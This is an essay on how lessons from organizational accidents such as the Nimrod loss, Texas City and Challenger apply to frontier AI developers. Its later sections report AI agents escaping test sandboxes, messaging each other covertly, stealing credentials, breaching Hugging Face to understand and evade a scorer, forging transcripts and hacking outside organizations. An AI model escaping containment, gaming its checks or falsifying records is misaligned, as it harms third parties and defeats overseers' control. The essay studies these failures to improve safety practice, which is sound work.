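# Where the lessons of organizational accidents apply to frontier AI developers, and where they mislead

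## What organizational accidents are and how their lessons reach AI developers

An organizational accident is an accident whose causes lie largely in an organization's decisions, structures and habits, often years before the event. The British psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He wrote about nuclear plants, airliners, chemical works and railways, which have so many defences that one person's slip is rarely enough to cause a disaster. Investigators usually find that someone, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, made the last mistake, but they also tend to find that most of the problems were already there when that person acted.

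Over the past few years, and far more often since 2025, engineers, academics and departing employees have applied the lessons of organizational accidents to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both enthusiasts and critics tend to underestimate how hard it is to tell whether the lessons fit. They came from specific accidents in specific industries, and some of the conditions that made them true there may not hold at frontier developers.

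Reason called these inherited problems latent conditions, meaning weaknesses in a system that do no harm until other events combine with them. For example, designers might run a duct of very hot air close to an aircraft's fuel system. As long as the insulation holds and no fuel escapes, the aircraft flies normally, perhaps for decades, and every flight looks like evidence that the design is safe. A fire starts only when fuel leaks and reaches a bare patch of the duct.

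Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, consider this picture out of date because it treats failures as random. They think risk depends on how the parts of the whole system interact, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The criticism has some force, because a single cause can open two holes at once. For example, budget cuts that remove an inspector may also remove the engineer who would have read the inspector's report.

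### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The hot duct example comes from a real aircraft, the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol plane that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 was supporting ground troops near Kandahar in Afghanistan. A fire broke out just after it had refuelled in mid-air. The crew turned for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded within minutes and all fourteen men on board died.

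The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most probably reached an exposed part of a hot-air duct. The basic layout dated from the 1960s. Engineers added more hot ducting around 1979 for an extra air-conditioning unit. In 1989, seventeen years before the fire, they completed the hazard by making the mid-air refuelling equipment permanent, which gave fuel a new way to spill.

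Much of the review is about why nobody caught it. After a defence review in 1998, the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics branches of its three services, and in 2000 the head of the merged organization set a target of cutting its output costs by a fifth in about five years. More reorganization followed. According to Haddon-Cave, financial pressure drove the reorganizations, which diluted the system that looked after airworthiness (whether an aircraft is fit to fly), and the people in charge of safety focused on savings and change programmes instead.

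The ministry still had one good chance to find the fault, when it had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found the result full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and did not tell its customer this when it presented the work. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave also found an underlying shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so people who should have been looking for hazards were writing up a conclusion they already held. He thought, plausibly but with hindsight, that a competent safety case would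 have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

### Four erosion mechanisms

An erosion mechanism is a process that weakens an organization's protection against a hazard without anyone deciding to weaken it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes four of these mechanisms from the accident literature, mainly from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. "Normalization of deviance" is Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

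Production pressure is pressure to meet a schedule, budget or competitive goal at the expense of caution. Everyone can see the consequences of a delay, while a skipped check usually has none that week. Over time, instead of asking those who want to proceed to show that it is safe, managers start asking those who want to wait to show that it is dangerous. This happened to the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. At the Ministry of Defence, the pressure came from the savings target. At Boeing, it came from competition with Airbus. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly to spare its customers the cost of simulator training, and each later compromise became harder to undo.

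False assurance from past success is the habit of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues call the inference logically invalid, which is a little too strong, because a hundred flights without a loss are some evidence of safety. But they are weak evidence about rare events. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, they remain compatible with a loss rate of about 3 in 100. They also provide little evidence once conditions change. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX to regulators by pointing to its good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Two of the airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

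Structural secrecy is the loss of safety information through ordinary division of labour and reporting lines, without any intent to hide it. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to dealing with small anomalies informally, because nobody could run a plant while treating every odd reading as a crisis. These workarounds succeeded, so few people reported them, and those with the authority to act never saw the pattern. Deliberate concealment is a different problem and needs different remedies. Haddon-Cave judged, for example, that BAE Systems deliberately kept quiet about its open hazards.

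Independent oversight weakens when those who check an organization come to depend on it or trust it too readily. Boeing employees acting as authorized representatives of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the agency nominally supervised. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Decades of mostly successful collaboration had replaced checking. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case was a smaller example of the same problem.

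### The case that AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work at once at frontier developers, none of which is much more than a decade old. They write that the organizations building the models face the dynamics that preceded earlier disasters, however capable the models become. In their account, a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift toward failure, because the drift takes place inside those processes. This does not require an "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the risk, weighs it against the profit and goes ahead. Their cases are Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. The Nimrod, which they do not discuss, would have supported the point about completed processes at least as well, because the people responsible finished and accepted the safety case while the fire risk remained.

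Some parts of the mapping are better supported than others. They plausibly describe production pressure as a race among a handful of companies, with added rivalry between the United States and China. Safety evaluations and red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) then look like friction, because they may delay a release or block a product. There is only thin support for their claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. They cite four works for it: Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of such races, and a 2025 paper on collaboration between developers. The first three are older than ChatGPT, so those three cannot be based on observations of how frontier developers make release decisions today.

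Barkett and colleagues argue that good benchmark scores and uneventful deployments create false assurance by raising everyone's confidence in the next, more capable model and in the tests that passed the last one. They add that the concern is no longer hypothetical, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. That incident certainly counts against confidence in containment, but it is an awkward example of false assurance, which develops over long periods when nothing visibly goes wrong.

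Their evidence for structural secrecy raises a similar doubt. They point out that safety teams, product teams and leadership work with different incentives and information, and cite the public departures of researchers who said their employers put products before safety. But a researcher who resigns over a company's priorities has often told the leadership what she thinks and lost the argument, which looks more like production pressure. Structural secrecy would keep her warning from reaching the leadership, and resignations are poor evidence of that.

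Barkett and colleagues make a stronger case about oversight. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They also run the tests and decide whether the results permit a release, which is close to the arrangement that Congress criticized at Boeing. The expertise needed to judge frontier models accumulates at the companies that build them, so the gap between insiders and outsiders widens every year. But the Federal Aviation Administration had independence to lose, whereas outside oversight of AI developers has, for the most part, never been strong. Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI "embryonic".

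Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full record of a drift toward disaster exists only after the disaster, and until then "consistency is not proof". The resignations and repeated revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with decay, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. The direction of the revisions may help distinguish the two, but only partly. The theory also developed around physical equipment. An engineer can remove a seal and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd output is an anomaly at all. AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. That awareness might help, but they doubt it is enough while the structure stays the same. They also concede that they treat companies and states together, although the two face different incentives.

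Selection is a further problem. They had good reason to choose three organizations that had already failed, since investigators had documented them exhaustively, but they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also rely on a review of thirty-three studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered work that applied the idea of normalized deviance, so it is unsurprising that it found these dynamics in each industry. This literature largely leaves open how many organizations faced the same pressures for decades without a disaster.

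The remedies they propose come mostly from the older industries. Safety staff should be able to halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule them. Formal objections should get written answers. Each new generation of models should need its own positive evidence of safety, whatever the record of the last one. Outside the companies, they want evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer, investigations like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and anonymous, no-fault incident reporting like aviation's.

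### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI after three and a half years, asked for the same sort of borrowing in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches and helped draft the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, his main target was "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. This method lets failures happen by design, and Robinson objects that each failure does more harm as models become more capable.

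He wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, which have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that an ordinary human error does not end in disaster. One of his examples shows why each safeguard needs another behind it. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a Hebrew account of the essay, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access after OpenAI had already tightened security following the Hugging Face incident. A monitoring system alerted the staff but did not switch the model off automatically, although it was supposed to.

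Robinson makes two requests, which Mint reproduces. He wants AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise that other fields already have, and he wants new science to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking" before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. These requests are in some tension, because a company's willingness to learn is the obstacle only if the needed knowledge already exists in nuclear power and aviation. If the needed science does not exist yet, hiring from a power station will supply only part of what is missing, and it would be good to know which part. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson admits he is still working out how the change would go in practice.

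OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Its claim about holding back models has some support, since it had shelved a planned launch that same week after the model failed its own safety tests. But the reply does not fully answer Robinson's complaint. He objects to a method that waits for problems and then fixes them, and a company can pause quite often while following that method. Outside testers of AI models are also not the people he had in mind when he wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other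 people do".

His essay is one person's testimony. He worked on safety reports and policy, so it is good evidence of how the pace felt to someone whose job was to document safety. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought it next to impossible to change the company from within because everything moved so fast, which is roughly how production pressure would look to an employee. It is much harder to show from his position that nuclear practice would have prevented the failures he lists.

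### The older doubt

The contrary view, that most such practices will not carry over, is older than Robinson's essay. Kroll and colleagues say that Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom in 2014, and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors in 2021 all assumed that AI is so new that traditional concepts of safety will fail and people must reinvent them from scratch. Kroll and colleagues reject this assumption. They argue that safety remains a matter of organizations, incentives and culture, whatever the components are, and that the preconditions of past disasters, such as constant rush and a dislike of bad news, are widespread in the technology industry. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, along with worries about hypothetical future systems. So they give much the same advice as Robinson while dismissing his main reason for it, an irreversible loss of control. The case for borrowing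 from safety science evidently does not depend on any one view of how bad the worst outcome could be.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and describes a broader set of objections. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of technology while AI is useful almost everywhere, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, that experts disagree about the risks, and that development is fast and its course uncertain. Most of these objections concern treaties, arms races and international inspectors, so they weaken the case for copying the International Atomic Energy Agency more than the case for adding a second shut-off mechanism to a training run. The last two also apply to such safeguards, because a plant's procedures depend on somebody knowing what the plant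 can do, and sceptics about high-reliability practice build on that point. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

Even advocates of applying these lessons to AI share some of the doubts. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, urges AI developers to learn from SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. But the essay also insists that people must understand a system before they can manage its risks. Naval engineers knew what seawater does to a hull, whereas the essay says that nobody yet understands general-purpose models well enough.

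### Three questions for each lesson

Examining the lessons of organizational accidents one at a time is more useful than arguing about whether AI is like nuclear power or aviation, because the answer differs from one lesson to the next. For each lesson, we can ask whether the cause is present at a frontier developer, whether it leads to harm by the same path, and whether the usual remedy is available.

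A lesson transfers in full only if all three answers are yes, and the answers can easily differ. A developer might have the same problem as NASA but be unable to use NASA's remedy. Or the original cause might be missing while something else starts the same sequence, in which case the lesson needs restating. Barkett and colleagues mostly address whether the causes are present, and Robinson writes mainly about remedies. The path from cause to harm gets the least attention, though that is where an analogy is most likely to fail unnoticed.

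Before the loss of the Nimrod, budget cuts had the Ministry of Defence trying to do the same work for a fifth less money. That cause is hard to find in its original form at frontier developers, because the leading AI companies are expanding. Globes reports a twelvefold jump in Anthropic's revenue ahead of its planned share offering.

If Haddon-Cave is right, the cuts set off reorganizations that thinned out and distracted the people who might have noticed the duct next to the fuel, a hazard that predated the cuts and was complete by 1989. Rapid growth could plausibly set off the same sequence, since a company that doubles in size also redraws its reporting lines and moves its experienced staff. There are hints of such upheaval at OpenAI, where, according to Mint, the head of safety has left and the company has dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. But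 this turnover does not show that anybody missed a hazard.

Restoring the money, the obvious remedy for cuts, would do little for a frontier developer that already spends freely. The ministry's more lasting response was to set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010, which it could staff with engineers who had spent their careers on military aircraft. An equivalent for AI would have to recruit most of its experts from the few companies it was meant to regulate. So the lesson about cuts applies only in part, because the cause is missing, only some of the path from cause to accident carries over, and the remedy is only half available. An inspector who visited a frontier developer looking for a shrinking budget would probably find spending rising, and might not ask whether anyone senior still had the time to read the safety case and the standing to reject it.

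## Learning when accidents are rare

Airliners used to crash often enough that investigators learned a good deal, and over the decades their findings changed cockpits, maintenance, training and air traffic control. A common objection to borrowing from aviation is that AI developers have had no comparable series of accidents to learn from. Barkett and colleagues partly agree. They note that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often through accidents, and they worry that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or to learn from.

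The objection assumes that hazardous industries learn mainly from a steady supply of disasters, which is mostly false, even for modern aviation. Its other assumption, that AI developers get little feedback of any kind, was reasonable until about the middle of 2026.

### Industries that rarely see a disaster

Most refineries never have a major accident, so their managers have to judge safety by other measures. Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, relied heavily on the injury rate. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Hot liquid spilled into an old vent stack that opened directly to the air, and its vapour caught fire. The explosion killed fifteen people, all in or near office trailers close to the unit, and injured about 180.

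The US Chemical Safety Board found that there had been eight earlier serious releases from the same stack, and that most start-ups of the unit had run with too much liquid in the tower. So Texas City had plenty of feedback before the explosion, but hardly any of it showed up in the numbers managers watched.

At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker, which reported on the company's five American refineries in January 2007. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were under control. Slips, falls and cuts are frequent and easy to count, but a company can halve them without addressing the causes of explosions, such as corroded pipes, unreliable alarms and overdue inspections. A frontier developer could make the same mistake with the rate of false or offensive answers from its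 chatbot, which is easy to measure but provides almost no evidence of whether a test environment will contain a model.

The aviation industry no longer learns mainly from crashes. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a large fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, and kept learning from flight data and from pilots' reports of things that nearly went wrong.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, argues that an organization with few accidents can learn more from each one by recording more aspects of it and collecting more than one interpretation. The organization can also learn from near-accidents and imagined accidents. But near-accidents are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that the system copes with it, and colleagues who agree on one reading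 may still be wrong.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses. Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a manager preparing to launch an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings: the mission went well, the flaw destroyed the spacecraft, or the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much higher than when the spacecraft was lost.

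In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive far more often than those who did not. The researchers had given both groups the same probability of wheel failure, so the earlier storms were not a reason to worry less, as they otherwise could have been. Losing an imaginary rover harms nobody, so these results cannot show how strong the effect is in a control room. They suggest that near misses can make people bolder unless somebody deliberately treats them as failures.

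### What a clean record can show

A developer that has released many models without a disaster has some evidence that its releases are safe, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose that every release has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that the releases are independent of one another. The chance of *n* releases without a disaster is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

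*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*. The space shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost. The approximation puts the upper limit after those flights at 12.5 per cent, and the exact formula puts it at 11.7 per cent, or more than one flight in nine. In an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that risk estimates inside NASA ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four flights without a loss were compatible with both estimates. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, about 1 in 68.

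For a developer with 20 clean model releases, the bound is 13.9 per cent. The actual risk may be far lower, but 20 releases are too few to rule out a risk that high. Lowering the bound below 1 per cent would take 299 clean releases, or about 25 years at one release a month.

Even that calculation is too favourable to the developer, because successive releases are not repeated trials of the same model. A new model can usually do things the last one could not, and developers increasingly give models tools, longer tasks and less supervision. If, for illustration, the probability of disaster grew by a tenth with each release, twenty clean releases would provide about as much evidence about the newest model as nine clean releases of models as risky as it is. The upper bound for the newest model would then rise from 13.9 to about 29 per cent. The risk could also fall if safeguards improve faster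 than capabilities, and we cannot tell from the clean record which is happening.

The releases also aren't independent, because a developer's models share training methods, tests and staff. A blind spot in one test may therefore explain all twenty results. Counting conversations instead of releases would give billions of trials, but only of harms that can happen in one conversation. Those trials provide very little evidence about what hundreds of agents might do over several days with network access.

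*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with outside inspections. It warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. The same rule would suit a clean safety record, although most developers' records would then cover only a very short period.

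### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent (a model that uses tools to work towards a goal) a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and ran the models in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

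Many agents had been given a task that nobody could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These agents looked for another way and found one in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the sandboxes could reach. They could communicate with each other by putting messages in the names of folders they created there.

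The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It describes about 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files over the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could get round the check.

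The agents first used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day, another uploaded a specially crafted data file that made a Hugging Face server reveal its passwords. By 13 July, agents had run their code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

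The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were trying to understand the scorer more than to steal answers. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to avoid being caught with it. Even a rich record of a single event can support more than one lesson, a problem March, Sproull and Tamuz would have recognized.

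Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. It connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, and only because agents had since attacked OpenAI's systems and set off an alert. OpenAI's investigators then found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

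### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to anticipate this. Agents first left each other notes in Artifactory, a package store, on 12 May, when one was looking for a missing file. By 26 May some agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into the network. The staff on call let the run continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the system. They responded quickly and thoroughly, taking the system offline, removing a password that all the sandboxes shared, blocking the vulnerable routes and reporting the flaw to the manufacturer.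 Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight GMT on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

The July repair addressed the hole that the agents had used, but not the wider problem that many agents, faced with impossible tasks, were searching for holes and sharing what they found. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet appreciate the importance of the message board. This looks much like the case of the lucky spacecraft in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, since an intrusion that had caused an outage but no outside harm led to a repair and a restart. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals" could have brought an earlier response. Hindsight matters here because a fair judgement of the decision on 27 June would depend on how many similar alerts the same people handled that month and how many came to nothing.

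OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR's independent investigation hardly covered this part of the story. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said they had noted anything important it took out. So the independent evidence is strongest on what the agents did and weakest on why the organization did not stop them, the question accident investigators would normally care about most.

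Because the warnings were missed, the research model went through part of its training while the message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by such means. Such rewards can make a model more likely to repeat the behavior. This has no parallel in aviation, where surviving a near miss does not make an aircraft more likely to have another.

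### Breaches at other developers

OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that required an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. Incidents at Anthropic suggest that this combination was less necessary than OpenAI's account implies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organizations, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The earliest dated from April. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

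The Anthropic agents did not need a clever escape, because the test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

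The numbers became much larger in late September, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would find problematic. The incidents ranged from failed attempts to successful escapes, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have harmed anybody.

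The backlog counts incidents but not the runs that produced them, so it cannot show whether models are becoming more or less likely to misbehave. Even a low rate can produce many incidents. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one test, where escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The backlog does show that developers have incidents to learn from. Their difficulty is closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who had too many small anomalies to treat each one as a crisis.

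The feedback also comes mostly from tests of hacking ability, where a breach is sudden and leaves traces on somebody's server. Developers learn much less from it about harms that build up slowly after release, or about models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Better records, shorter lives

A test of an AI agent leaves a fuller record than an air crash, which leaves wreckage, recorders and sometimes witnesses. The record covers nearly everything the agent did and includes its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. At the end of July, Anthropic could find breaches from April because the records still existed. A refinery manager in 2005 could not have searched 141,000 start-ups for the ones where the liquid level rose too high.

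Developers can also rerun an event with one thing changed, which aviation can do only in simulators. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks off-limits systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that the bare research set-up was a large part of the problem, but the experiments were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself. The company also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This result is less impressive because OpenAI expanded the monitoring with that breach in mind.

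The records also have weaknesses. The incident produced so much text that METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Some of the agents under investigation had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful small forgeries, in which the command shown was not the command that ran. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different copies of the record, but an investigator would still want to know which copy can be relied on in the way a flight recorder can.

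Lessons about a particular AI model go out of date faster than lessons about an aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so they can fix a fault in the aircraft that had it. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and restricted access to it. That was sensible, but whatever investigators learned about the model's behavior now applies to its successors only by analogy. Lessons about the systems around a model last longer, because a password shared by thousands of agents is a bad idea whichever model is using it.

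In September, OpenAI responded faster to a model getting past its internet limits than it had in May and June, when it saw similar behaviour and let it go on for weeks. The September model, the one in Robinson's example, did this during training on the 20th to contact a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shut-off failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Nuclear operators test their shutdown systems on a schedule because a last defence that is rarely used can stop working without anyone noticing.

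### Reporting without blame

One developer's near miss is most useful to the others before they have had their own. Aviation learned this on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way for the warning to reach TWA.

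The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and close calls, and analysts remove the names before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

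Barkett and colleagues want something similar for AI. The idea is a good one, but the original's anonymity and protection from punishment would be hard to copy. A close call described without names could have come from any of dozens of airlines, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a competitor might quickly guess which one was involved. Pilots feared losing their licences, and one agency could promise not to take them. A developer has to think about customers, competitors and several prosecutors. Axios reported that within six weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. No single agency could promise protection from all of that, and it isn't obvious that one should when somebody else's servers have been broken into.

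Even independent investigators have to consider how their reports will affect future access if they can investigate only by invitation. METR acknowledges that it knew while drafting that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions.

### What developers must report

The rules now in force would not have required developers to disclose much of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.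 According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold. A reporting rule that depends so heavily on injuries shares some of the weakness of BP's statistics, because it is least informative in the years before anyone gets hurt.

OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules cover serious incidents with the most capable models. But GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, points out that those rules do not require an independent outside investigation. It adds that the public heard of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, the companies that suffered them and the developers themselves. Public databases do not fill this gap, because they rely on information that is already public. For example, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026),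 an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of events that Anthropic had disclosed.

In October, the US government moved towards a broader duty. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing, unable to load a practice form, had found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and a few days later it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. If the process covers harmless episodes like the visa forms, it will go well beyond California's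 law. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it asks for every odd event, which could overwhelm the officials who read the reports, or only for events that resemble a known route to disaster.

A report is only the start of an investigation. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whose argument appears in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI accidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence, hire outside experts and require airlines to preserve wreckage. The closest equivalent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025, according to Mother Jones.

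An AI version would need some powers that the transport board does not. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, its questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. To answer them, investigators would have to examine how a company trains its models, which is among its most valuable secrets. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. By then the developer may have moved on to another model, so an early report on the basic facts would probably help the rest of the industry more than a perfect one a year later.

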